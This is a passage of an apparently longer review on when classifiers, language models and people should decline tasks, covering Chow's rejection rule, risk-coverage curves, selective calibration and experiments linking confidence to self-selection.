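In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow set out the basic rule for when a classifier should answer. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount c for declining. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is above 1 − c and decline otherwise. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this as the Bayes optimal decision, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected penalty if the probabilities are correct. When the penalty for declining is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. When it is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5, which is right for an agent whose failures do as much harm as its successes do good.

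The rule depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. An agent that states 0.99 when its true chance is 0.85 still makes the right choice, although it overstates its chance of success to the customer by 14 points.

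Errors in the estimated probabilities do affect the choice when they move a case across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Suppose the repair agent states a 0.85 chance of success for jobs in two repositories, but succeeds 85% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If declining a job has a loss of 0.2 and failing has a loss of 1, each job it takes from the second repository has an expected loss of 0.3, so it should decline those jobs. Raising the threshold above 0.85 for both repositories would also exclude jobs worth taking in the first. If the agent overstates its chances by 15 points throughout the second repository, a threshold of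 0.95 there and 0.8 in the first would fix the problem.

### Coverage, risk and a guaranteed error rate

Chow's rule needs a price for declining, which can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An alternative is to describe the whole trade-off and let the user pick a point on it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, represent a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g is 1 for a case the system accepts and 0 for one it declines. Writing E for the average over the pool,

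coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[error × g] / E[g]

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how many cases a system could answer if it must never be wrong. They assumed noise-free data and a family of candidate rules that includes the true one. The best strategy is to keep every rule that fits the training examples and answer only when all of them agree. With a finite family, the share of declined cases falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite family, such as all linear classifiers, there are distributions for which any system that is never wrong must decline every case. So even under ideal conditions, a threshold on a confidence score is not always the best way to choose which cases to answer.

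Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained classifier and look for a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. Their algorithm sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence and tries the middle value as a threshold. It counts the errors among the n cases at or above that value, then solves this equation for b, an upper limit on the true error rate:

Σ (j from 0 to the number of errors) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / k

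Here δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. The search tries k thresholds, where k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelled cases, rounded up. If b is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Dividing δ by k allows for the chance that one of several thresholds looks good by luck.

The limit can be loose in small samples. Suppose an auditor has results for 100 repair jobs, and the chosen threshold accepts 60 of them, all successes. With δ = 0.05 and k = 7, the equation becomes (1 − b)^60 = 0.05 / 7, so b is 0.079, which guarantees only that the error rate is below 8%.

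Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it had to classify every image. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and misclassified 4.9%. The test error stayed below the calculated limit for all six targets.

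The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It limits the error rate but does not require stated confidence to match accuracy; the confidence only has to rank the cases usefully. A system could meet a 1% error target while stating 70% confidence on every case it accepts. Its customer would do better to rely on the guaranteed limit than on the 70%.

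### The risk-coverage curve and what it leaves out

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. It is built by accepting tasks one at a time, from highest to lowest confidence. In the example below, agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks with the same results. B is more confident than A on every task, but both rank the tasks in the same order. Each row adds one task, and the risk and overconfidence gaps are calculated over all the tasks accepted so far.

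| Coverage | Result of added task | Selective risk | A's confidence | A's gap | B's confidence | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | success | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 20% | success | 0 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 30% | failure | 0.33 | 0.70 | +0.06 | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| 40% | success | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.93 | +0.21 |
| 50% | success | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.91 | +0.15 |
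| 60% | success | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 70% | failure | 0.29 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| 80% | success | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.45 | +0.03 |
| 90% | failure | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.09 | 0.40 | +0.07 |
| 100% | failure | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.35 | +0.10 |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the average of the selective risks over all N steps:

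AURC = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

The ten risks add up to 2.22, so the area is 0.222. It would be 0.113 if all six successes came first, and 0.40 on average if the order were random. A failure at high confidence adds the most to the area because it stays in the accepted set at every later step. The failure in third place contributes 0.143 of the 0.222, and the one in last place contributes 0.010.

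Areas from different papers may not be comparable. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) joins the points with straight lines, starting from a risk of 1 at zero coverage. That method gives an area of 0.252 for the same ten tasks.

Agents A and B have identical risk-coverage curves because the curve depends only on the order of the tasks, but their calibration differs. If each takes its top five tasks, A's underconfidence grows from 5 points on the pool to 10 on the accepted tasks, while B's overconfidence grows from 10 points to 15. The selection effect is −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B. The calibration slope, measured between the top five and bottom five tasks, is 1.33 for A and 0.8 for B.

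Plotting both the overconfidence gap and the risk against coverage would show the difference. The gap at 100% coverage is the gap on the pool, and the selection effect at any other coverage is the gap there minus the gap at 100%. The plot needs wide error bars at low coverage, where there are few accepted tasks. In the example, a single failure moves B's gap from −0.02 to +0.30. Fisch and colleagues instead plot a version of calibration error against coverage, but this measure is biased upward in small samples, so it can appear to rise at low coverage.

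Luo and colleagues found this conflict between ranking and calibration when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on questions that require several pieces of evidence. One version received a reward that included the Brier score, to improve its calibration. Another gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, with larger gains and losses on the answers it ranked highest in confidence. On similar test questions, the calibration reward produced an ECE of 0.05 and an area of 0.51. The ranking reward produced a better area, 0.44, but an ECE of 0.24. The second model would therefore suit a customer who needs the best answers, but not one who needs to know how far to trust each answer.

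A low ECE on the whole pool can also be misleading. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 medical conditions from intensive-care patients' records and chest X-rays. One model, MedFuse, had an overall ECE of about two percentage points, but it was severely miscalibrated on individual conditions, especially rare ones. Its AUROC was 0.739 when it had to judge every case, but averaged 0.705 across coverage levels when it could withhold its least certain predictions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised its average AUROC across coverage levels to 0.764, even though its overall ECE rose to nearly five percentage points.

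### Declining cases to improve calibration

Fisch and colleagues train a selector to decline cases where the model's confidence is unreliable, whereas most selectors decline cases the model is likely to get wrong. They aim for selective calibration, which means that among accepted cases with the same stated probability, the outcome occurs at that rate. The selector could accept a patient with a stated cancer risk of 30% if about 30% of such patients develop cancer, and decline one with a stated risk of 2% if that figure is unreliable.

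Their toy example has two groups of cases, each with stated confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the reliable group, the outcome occurs exactly as often as stated. In the unreliable group, its frequency is the stated confidence plus a fixed amount Δ, capped at 100%. If 70% of cases are in the reliable group and Δ is 0.2, the calibration error over all cases is 0.054. A selector that accepts only the reliable group has 70% coverage and no calibration error. A selector that accepts every case with confidence above 0.5 still has an error of 0.048, because both groups are mixed at each confidence level. To improve calibration at a given confidence level, a selector must use other information, such as which group a case belongs to.

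Fisch and colleagues also prove that for any model, distribution of cases and required coverage, there is a selector that declines some cases and leaves the model's calibration error on the accepted cases no higher than on the full pool. The guarantee is modest because the improvement may be zero, a perfectly calibrated subset may not exist, and the proof does not show how to find a good selector from limited data.

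The selector is a small neural network trained separately, leaving the original model unchanged. Its inputs are the model's confidence, its predicted category and several measures of how unusual the case is. The training loss rises when the selector accepts two cases with similar confidence whose actual outcomes are both far from that confidence. A second term stops the selector from declining everything. To prepare for unfamiliar data, the selector trains on altered copies of the original data, such as images with changed contrast or rotation. Training can concentrate on the copies with the worst calibration. Unlabelled cases are then used to set the threshold that gives the desired coverage.

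The loss is only a substitute for calibration error. It compares confidence with individual outcomes, which are 0 or 1, so even calibrated estimates incur a penalty. The expected squared difference is 0.25 for a calibrated estimate of 0.5 and 0.09 for one of 0.9. The loss therefore somewhat favors selecting confident cases, regardless of their calibration.

That preference did not dominate in a test on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital whose data was not used in training. The trained selector accepted cases with a mix of stated risks similar to that of the whole pool. A selector based on confidence alone mostly accepted patients whom the model considered unlikely to develop cancer, and it declined a disproportionate number of those who did develop it. Across the lung scans and two sets of corrupted images, the trained selector reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18%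 to 25% compared with standard methods such as a confidence threshold. Some selectors that declined cases only because they looked unusual made calibration worse than accepting every case.

Fisch and colleagues' selector can only choose among the model's existing estimates. Zollo and colleagues add a recalibrator, a simple formula that adjusts the stated confidence, and train it together with the selector. Common recalibrators have one or two adjustable numbers, so they cannot correct every kind of error at once. When the selector declines the cases that don't fit the formula, the recalibrator can correct the others more accurately.

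Suppose an agent must accept 70 of these 100 tasks, and the recalibrator can only add or subtract a constant.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.7 |

Selection alone can reduce the ECE to 0.16 at best, by keeping all the tasks rated 0.6, which have the smallest error, and 40 of the others. Recalibration alone reduces it to 0.09 on all 100 tasks by subtracting 0.2 from every estimate. Combining the two brings the ECE to zero, by declining the tasks rated 0.6 and subtracting 0.2 from the rest. But if the selector chooses first, without anticipating the correction, it keeps the tasks rated 0.6, and subtracting the best constant from the estimates then leaves an ECE of 0.13.

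In Zollo and colleagues' experiments on medical images and other image classification tasks, joint training consistently gave lower calibration error than the other selection and recalibration methods they tested. Much of the possible reduction came from recalibration, so it makes sense to correct an agent's stated confidence before building a complicated selector, if outcomes from similar tasks are available. Zollo and colleagues also train for an exact coverage, because the best set of cases for calibration at 70% coverage may not contain the best set at 50%.

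### Experiments with models that answer questions

In the clearest test of calibration on accepted answers, those answers were better calibrated than the full set. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 still frames from each video, chose one of five answers and stated its confidence. Ortiz then applied a range of confidence thresholds to the same answers.

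| Coverage | Accepted answers | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 296 | 23.6% | 0.067 |
| 63.7% | 191 | 9.4% | 0.018 |
| 17.3% | 52 | 1.9% | 0.009 |

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the calibration slope. Over the whole set, mean confidence was about 0.83 and accuracy was 76%, a gap of +0.07. At the threshold that gave 63.7% coverage, mean confidence was about 0.92 and accuracy was 91%, a gap of about +0.02. The 105 answers below that threshold had a mean confidence of about 0.66, and half were right. Accuracy was therefore about 40 points higher for accepted answers than for rejected ones, while mean confidence was only 26 points higher, which gives a slope of about 1.5. A slope above 1 makes overconfidence shrink as the threshold rises, as it did here.

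The result at 17.3% coverage is much weaker evidence. It rests on 52 answers, of which one was wrong, and a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate extends to about 10%. Mean confidence also cannot exceed 1, so the overconfidence gap cannot exceed the error rate. With 1.9% of the answers wrong, the gap could be at most +0.019, however poor the model's estimates were. An agent that fails 40% of the tasks it accepts could have a gap as large as +0.40. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of questions, and the same model might have a slope below 1 on harder tasks.

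If a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, accepting only its more confident answers raises the error rate on accepted cases. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 language models on 524 items covering skills such as learning, attention and social reasoning. The models indicated whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Cacioli combined the two responses into a confidence score from 0 to 3.

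DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of the items correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% on the 30% of answers with the highest scores and to 11.3% on the top 10%. It kept about 95 answers, a quarter of which were right, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. Its AUROC was 0.031, so reversing the score would have separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Misreading the keep-or-withdraw question could produce this pattern as easily as an inability to judge answers.

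For most of the other models, confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones only modestly better than chance. The 14 models whose confidence passed Cacioli's validity checks had a mean AUROC of 0.624. Keeping the most confident 70% of answers raised their accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and was no more accurate on those than on the ones it withdrew. Results also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.965 on items testing executive function and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, on those testing prospective regulation. The confidence score is not a probability, so the study can measure discrimination but not whether any of these models was overconfident on its accepted answers.

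Asking a model to check its own answers can improve how well its confidence ranks them, depending on the questions. Phalod compared five small models' self-checks with the probabilities they assigned to their chosen answers. For Qwen-7B, the self-check reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.364 to 0.143 on science questions, but only from 0.416 to 0.371 on questions built around common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, the self-check lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to approve its own wrong answer.

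Confident errors can also make a strict error target impossible to reach. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on general and medical questions. One of their uncertainty measures samples several answers to a question and checks how much their meanings differ, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time is scored as certain. With Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions received the same score of nearly zero uncertainty, so no threshold could separate them.

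Phillips and colleagues tuned each threshold to a target error rate on one set of questions, then measured the actual error rate on another. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds based on disagreement among answers or on the model's own word probabilities missed strict targets by a wide margin. Error rates came much closer to the targets when they added a second predictor, which uses the model's internal activity while it reads the question to estimate whether it will be right. On general-knowledge questions, this predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.888 across the four models, compared with 0.752 to 0.884 for disagreement among sampled answers. Confidence estimated before answering can therefore be about as informative as estimates that require several attempts, at least for short factual questions.

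### When the cases change

Ortiz repeated the video test with six frames per video instead of up to 18. Overall accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.6%, and mean confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, so overconfidence grew by about one point. At the same confidence threshold, the share of answers accepted fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but their error rate barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Ortiz concludes that confidence fails to track the evidence, because it fell by only about 3% when the number of frames fell by two thirds. However, calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames.

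Ortiz found a larger problem in a separate test that used the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters. With frames from the whole video, mean confidence was 0.871 and accuracy was 82.4%, a gap of about 5 points. With frames from only the first half, the model lost evidence that some answers depended on. Accuracy fell to 77.3% but mean confidence fell only to 0.861, so the gap grew to about 9 points. The gap was about as large when the model saw only the second half.

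Calibration training may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model trained for calibration had an expected calibration error of 0.05 on questions like those in its training and 0.23 on six other question sets. On those six sets, training for correct answers alone raised the risk-coverage area, where lower is better, from 0.44 to 0.47. Training with the ranking reward lowered it to 0.41.

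Luo and colleagues also tried to reach 75% accuracy on a medical exam by choosing thresholds on one half of the questions and testing them on the other. On the questions it accepted, the model trained for calibration was 81.0% accurate in the first half but missed the target in the second, with 72.2%. The model trained for ranking was 78.9% accurate in both. But the calibration-trained model accepted only about 18 questions in the second half, compared with about 38 for the ranking-trained model, so one more correct answer would have put it above 75%. Both models had to decline at least 97% of the questions to get near 75% accuracy.

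Models can be trained to be less confident on unfamiliar cases, but this can make them worse on familiar ones. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) uses a selective calibration step to reduce this trade-off by declining cases on which the model is likely to be miscalibrated.

All these experiments have answers for the declined cases. Some benchmarks of factual knowledge, such as SimpleQA, instead let a model decline a question and record it as not attempted. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 450 right. Its selective risk is 25%, and if it stated its confidence, an evaluator could calculate the gap on those 600. But if the model had attempted the other 400, it might have got 40 right, or 300. In the first case it was right to decline most of them, while in the second it would have been as accurate on the questions it declined as on those it attempted. An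 evaluator could distinguish the two cases, or calculate the gap on all 1,000 questions, only by forcing the model to attempt the other 400.

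## Experiments with people who choose what to attempt

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) had students answer every question on a test and rate their confidence in each answer, and also take the same test with permission to skip questions. The forced round includes a confidence rating and a result for every question a student skipped when allowed to, so the published averages are enough to calculate the selection effect.

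In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test. About half wrote their own answers, and the rest picked from five options. In the second round, answering was optional. Students earned money for right answers, lost money for wrong ones, and could skip questions without gaining or losing any. The second experiment gave 30 students a test that mixed standard questions with deceptive ones, which tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

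| Questions | All answers: confidence, share right | Gap | Volunteered answers: confidence, share right | Gap | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.58, 0.55 | +0.03 | 0.89, 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Second experiment, standard | 0.31, 0.28 | +0.03 | 0.83, 0.75 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Second experiment, deceptive | 0.32, 0.12 | +0.20 | 0.67, 0.21 | +0.46 | +0.26 |

These gaps come from group averages, so a difference of a point or two means little. In the first experiment, the students' confidence was about as accurate on the answers they volunteered as on all their answers. On the deceptive questions, choosing what to answer more than doubled their overconfidence.

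The calibration slope explains the difference. In the first experiment, about 25% of withheld answers and 85% of volunteered answers were right, and mean confidence was 0.29 for withheld answers and 0.89 for volunteered ones, so the slope was about 1. On the deceptive questions, the share of right answers rose only from about 6% for withheld answers to 21% for volunteered ones, while mean confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.67, so the slope was about 0.3. The standard questions in the same test had a slope of about 0.9.

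The students were no choosier on the deceptive questions, which misled them, than on the standard ones. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the average student volunteered an answer when their confidence exceeded 0.68 on standard questions and 0.63 on deceptive ones. The students volunteered answers to about ten of the 30 deceptive questions and got about two right, though they needed to get half of the answers they volunteered right to break even.

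The deceptive questions were harder, but difficulty does not explain the result. Koriat and Goldsmith combined 12 standard questions with 18 very difficult ones to match the difficulty of the deceptive set. On this combined set, 11% of students' answers were right when they had to answer every question, and 63% were right when they could skip questions. The figures for the deceptive set were 12% and 21%. Most students could not think of an answer to the very difficult questions, so they knew to skip them.

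These students behaved much like a theoretical agent that chooses by confidence alone. In the first experiment, a single confidence threshold for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. The students also adjusted their thresholds to the stakes, but not by enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, answering was worthwhile above a confidence of 0.50, and the average threshold was 0.61. When the penalty was ten times the reward, the break-even point was 0.91, and the average threshold was 0.84.

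With the larger penalty, slight overconfidence was enough to turn an expected gain into a loss. The students' mean confidence in the answers they volunteered was 0.93, which implies an average gain of 0.23 shekels per answer. Just under 90% of the answers were right, so the average result was a loss of about 0.14 shekels per answer. The students had less reason for caution than these payoffs suggest, because Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay a net loss.

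Students rated their confidence in each answer after finding it, so the experiment resembles an agent deciding whether to submit finished work more than one deciding whether to start.

### Choosing a question and choosing an answer

Forecasting tournaments raise a related problem when entrants pick their own questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, point out that the Brier score and similar rules score only the forecasts people submit and don't account for which questions they chose. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who picks questions with a 95% chance of a particular outcome can expect a Brier score of about 0.05. Another who picks questions with a 60% chance can expect 0.24, even if the two would have scored the same on the same questions. Merkle and colleagues study whether the choice of questions is informative about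 a forecaster's ability.

A forecasting question resolves whether or not a given person answers it, so an evaluator knows the outcome of a skipped question but not the confidence the forecaster would have stated. When an agent states its confidence that it can complete a repair job and then declines the job, the evaluator does not learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

Making a choice might also change confidence directly, because people may feel committed to what they chose. Sniezek, Paese and Switzer (1990), in *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice*, tested this idea with 104 students and two-option general-knowledge questions. The details here come from Jonathan Chow's 1999 thesis, *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*. One group chose an answer and rated its chance of being right. Another rated an answer the experimenters had circled arbitrarily.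 A third gave no answer and estimated its chance of answering correctly, which is the closest of the three to in-advance confidence.

The people who chose were the least overconfident and got more answers right, although Sniezek and colleagues had expected them to be the most overconfident. In a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates, which Chow also reviews, 128 students answered general-knowledge questions and predicted basketball results. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.8 points when students chose an answer and rated it on a scale from 0 to 100%, and by 16.5 points when they rated an answer that was already circled. Both teams suggested that a circled answer draws attention to reasons in its favor and away from the alternative.

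Later results are mixed. Chow also found more overconfidence about circled answers, but only among participants whose instructions had made them feel more personally involved in the task. A 1998 study by Scherer and De La Castro found instead that people who chose their answers were more overconfident. On balance, there is little support for the idea that choosing an answer inflates confidence. However, none of these participants could skip a question, so the experiments do not show what happens when people choose their tasks.

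### Deciding how much to stake on an answer

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, asked whether people who make reasoning errors choose to stake less on their answers. They recruited 2,153 people online and gave them 15 problems known to produce errors, such as estimating compound growth or bidding for a company of uncertain value. After each problem, most participants made a second decision in a group of ten. Depending on the experiment, they bet on their answer, bid for the right to a bonus if it was correct, or decided how many votes to cast for it. Others only stated the probability that their answer was right, and some did both.

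In the betting experiment, people staked an average of 65 of their 100 points when their answer was right and 47 when it was wrong. Only 29% of the answers were right, but these averages imply that about 36% of the points staked were on right answers.

The effect varied widely between problems. Self-selection greatly reduced errors in compound growth and reasoning several steps ahead, but had almost no effect on base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is. It made the group's result slightly worse on the company-bidding problem, which people get wrong because of the winner's curse.

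Enke and colleagues had predicted that these differences would depend on how well confidence tracks performance. The correlation between stated confidence and being right ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. It was negative for six of the 15 problems, though only two of those six differed reliably from zero. Self-selection helped more on problems where this correlation was higher (r = 0.76 when the two were measured in different people, and 0.93 when they were measured in the same people). To check whether chance could explain the differences between problems, they randomly re-paired confidence ratings with results 10,000 times. The real correlations varied more across problems than those in any simulation.

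People were overconfident on all 15 problems, but the size of their overconfidence was only weakly correlated with how much self-selection helped (about −0.3, which could be chance). This fits the theory, because adding ten points to everyone's confidence doesn't change the order of the bidders, so the same people win the auction.

If the calibration slope is between 0 and 1, self-selection raises the success rate but also widens the overconfidence gap. Enke and colleagues do not report slopes, but their correlations allow a rough estimate. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the results and divided by the standard deviation of confidence. When each result is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the results is at most 0.5. Even with the highest correlation, 0.39, the slope could reach 1 only if the standard deviation of confidence were below 20 points, which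 would be a narrow spread for answers on a slider from 0 to 100. The most confident participants were therefore probably more overconfident than average on most of these problems.

This result concerns different people working on the same problem, whereas an agent choosing its work compares different tasks. Confidence was a better guide for comparing tasks, since average confidence on each of the 15 problems correlated at 0.75 with the share of people who got it right. Someone's confidence can therefore be a reasonable guide to which problems are hard even when it is a poor guide to whether they have made the usual mistake on a given one.

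Enke and colleagues also asked 38 researchers and graduate students, most of them in behavioral or experimental economics, to predict the results. These experts consistently overestimated how strongly confidence was linked to performance and how much self-selection helped.

### Choosing a harder task for more pay

In the experiments so far, people produced an answer and then decided whether to use it. In *Choosing Complexity* (Gill and Qiao, 2026), people chose a task before starting it, as an agent with a list of jobs would. Each of 307 students saw two pairs of tasks and picked one task from each pair. Every task gave a rule for which letter to type in response to letters from the computer, and a student succeeded by typing 20 letters correctly within 60 seconds. The harder task in each pair had a more complicated rule and paid more.

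| Pair | Pay for success, easier task | Pay for success, harder task | Pay for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $6.50 | $11.00 | $1.00 |

In the second pair, success adds $5.50 to the failure payment on the easier task and $10.00 on the harder one. The harder task has the higher expected pay if the student's chance of success on it is more than 55% of their chance on the easier task. A student who would always complete the easier task and would complete the harder one 60% of the time would earn more on average from the harder one, despite failing more often. A lower success rate on chosen tasks is therefore not in itself evidence of overconfidence.

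Gill and Qiao estimated that about 80% of students chose the task with the higher expected pay in the second pair. Nearly all the others took the harder task when the easier one would have paid more on average. About half the students took the harder task, so nearly two in five of those who took it made this mistake. Most of these mistakes cost little in expected pay. Across all students, the chosen task's expected pay averaged 93% of the better task's.

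These figures depend on a statistical model because no student attempted the task they turned down. Students who took the harder task may have had skills that Gill and Qiao did not measure, so their success rate would overstate how well the others would have done on it. The model estimates these unmeasured differences from each student's two choices and the results. It covers only the second pair because almost everyone who took the easier task in the first pair succeeded, leaving too few failures to analyze.

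Students' confidence in their own ability also influenced which task they chose. Before the tasks, they took an 11-question reasoning test and guessed their score. Among students with the same score, those who guessed two questions too high were about 21 percentage points more likely to take the harder task than those who guessed two too low. Gill and Qiao cite a 1999 experiment by Camerer and Lovallo as earlier evidence that overconfidence leads people to enter competitions too often.

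Nearly all the mistakes favored the harder task, but students' guesses about the test were roughly balanced between too high and too low. Overconfidence about the test therefore can't fully explain why students erred toward the harder task. They may have misjudged the harder rule, or preferred a challenge. Gill and Qiao did not ask students to estimate their chance of success on either task, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

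### Which designs cover the declined tasks

Measuring a selection effect requires both a stated confidence and a result for the tasks people declined. Few of these experiments have both.

| Study | What people could decline | Confidence on declined items | Results on declined items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and Goldsmith | Giving an answer | Yes | Yes |
| Enke and colleagues | Staking points or votes on an answer | Yes, for some participants | Yes |
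| Gill and Qiao | One of two tasks | No | No, estimated by a model |
| Sniezek and colleagues | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Only Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment has published averages that give the gap on both sets, and it tested 101 students at one university on general knowledge. In Enke and colleagues' experiments, 314 participants stated their confidence and chose a stake for the same answers. Their data could show how the gap changes as the stake rises, but the paper reports only the change in the share of right answers.

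Experiments on task choice or entry into competitions can show that people take on too much, but researchers have to infer why. Someone who enters a contest and loses money may have overestimated their chance of winning, underestimated how many others would enter, or enjoyed competing. Asking people to state a probability for each option, including the one they reject, would narrow down the explanations.

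### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On two-option general-knowledge questions, where guessing gets half right, people switch from overconfident to underconfident when they answer about 75% correctly. The cause of the effect is part of a long dispute over whether overconfidence comes from a bias in how people think or from how researchers measure it.

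People may become overconfident because they look for evidence in a biased way. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people who have chosen an answer look for reasons to justify it and disregard reasons against it. When participants had to list reasons for and against each option before answering, their confidence became markedly more accurate. *When deciding creates overconfidence* argues that, before choosing, people interpret new information in favor of whichever option is ahead, and so become too confident in the one they finally choose. Researchers have observed this distortion in physicians, auditors and salespeople as well as students.

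*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* proposes that people pick options they already overestimate, so their excess confidence should be present before they choose. If people instead convince themselves that a choice was right after making it, the excess confidence should appear afterward. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants for their confidence in every option before they know they will have to choose.

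Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the evidence for bias came from the choice of questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, for which the usual clues suggest the wrong answer. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions chosen this way, or by an undescribed procedure, with 35 from questions sampled at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of large German cities.

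| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.73 | 0.64 | +0.09 |
| Random samples | 0.73 | 0.72 | +0.01 |

Participants were equally confident on both kinds of question but less accurate on the selected ones. This matches the second term of the formula in the theory section, a lower success rate at the same confidence, because the quiz writers selected on something that participants' confidence did not reflect. Part of the difference remained at equal difficulty. Among sets where participants got about 65% right, the gap was +0.10 for selected questions and +0.05 for random samples. These sets came from different studies with different participants, so other differences between the studies could also contribute.

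The same criticism applies to some of the experiments above. Enke and colleagues chose problems because people get them wrong, so overconfidence on all 15 problems is little evidence of how common it is in everyday decisions. Likewise, the +0.26 selection effect on Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions shows that the effect can be that large, but it isn't an estimate of the usual size.

### How noise produces the same pattern

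Juslin and colleagues also show that the hard-easy effect can arise without any bias. One source is the limited range of the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100% on a two-option question. If people make small random errors when they turn a feeling of certainty into a number, someone who is completely certain can only err downward, and someone who is guessing can only err upward. This creates underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones. They estimated the standard deviation of these errors at about 14 points, which would produce a gap of about +0.06 when half the answers are right and −0.06 when all of them are.

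The hard-easy effect can also arise by chance, because the success rate is used twice, once to measure difficulty and once to calculate the gap between confidence and success. Suppose four groups each have a mean confidence of 75% and a true success rate of 75%, so all are perfectly calibrated. By luck, two groups get 80% of their questions right and two get 70%. The first two then appear underconfident by five points and the other two overconfident by five. A researcher who plots the gap against the success rate will find a hard-easy effect due entirely to luck. Measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and the gap on the other avoids this problem.

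Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. Before correction, the gap fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in the success rate. Correcting for the ends of the scale alone reduced this to 4.1 points, splitting the questions alone reduced it to 4.2, and doing both reduced it to 2.0, which could be due to chance. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up, and their review covers only two-option general-knowledge questions.

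Double-counting could also affect Gill and Qiao's measure of overconfidence, which subtracts a student's test score from the score they guessed. A student who was unlucky on an 11-question test will look overconfident even if they judged their own ability well. So among students with the same score, some who look overconfident may really be more able. That would help explain why, in the second pair of tasks, students who guessed two questions too high earned about $1.58 more than students with the same score who guessed two too low, a result Gill and Qiao call a puzzle. It would also mean that part of the link between overconfidence and harder tasks reflects ability.

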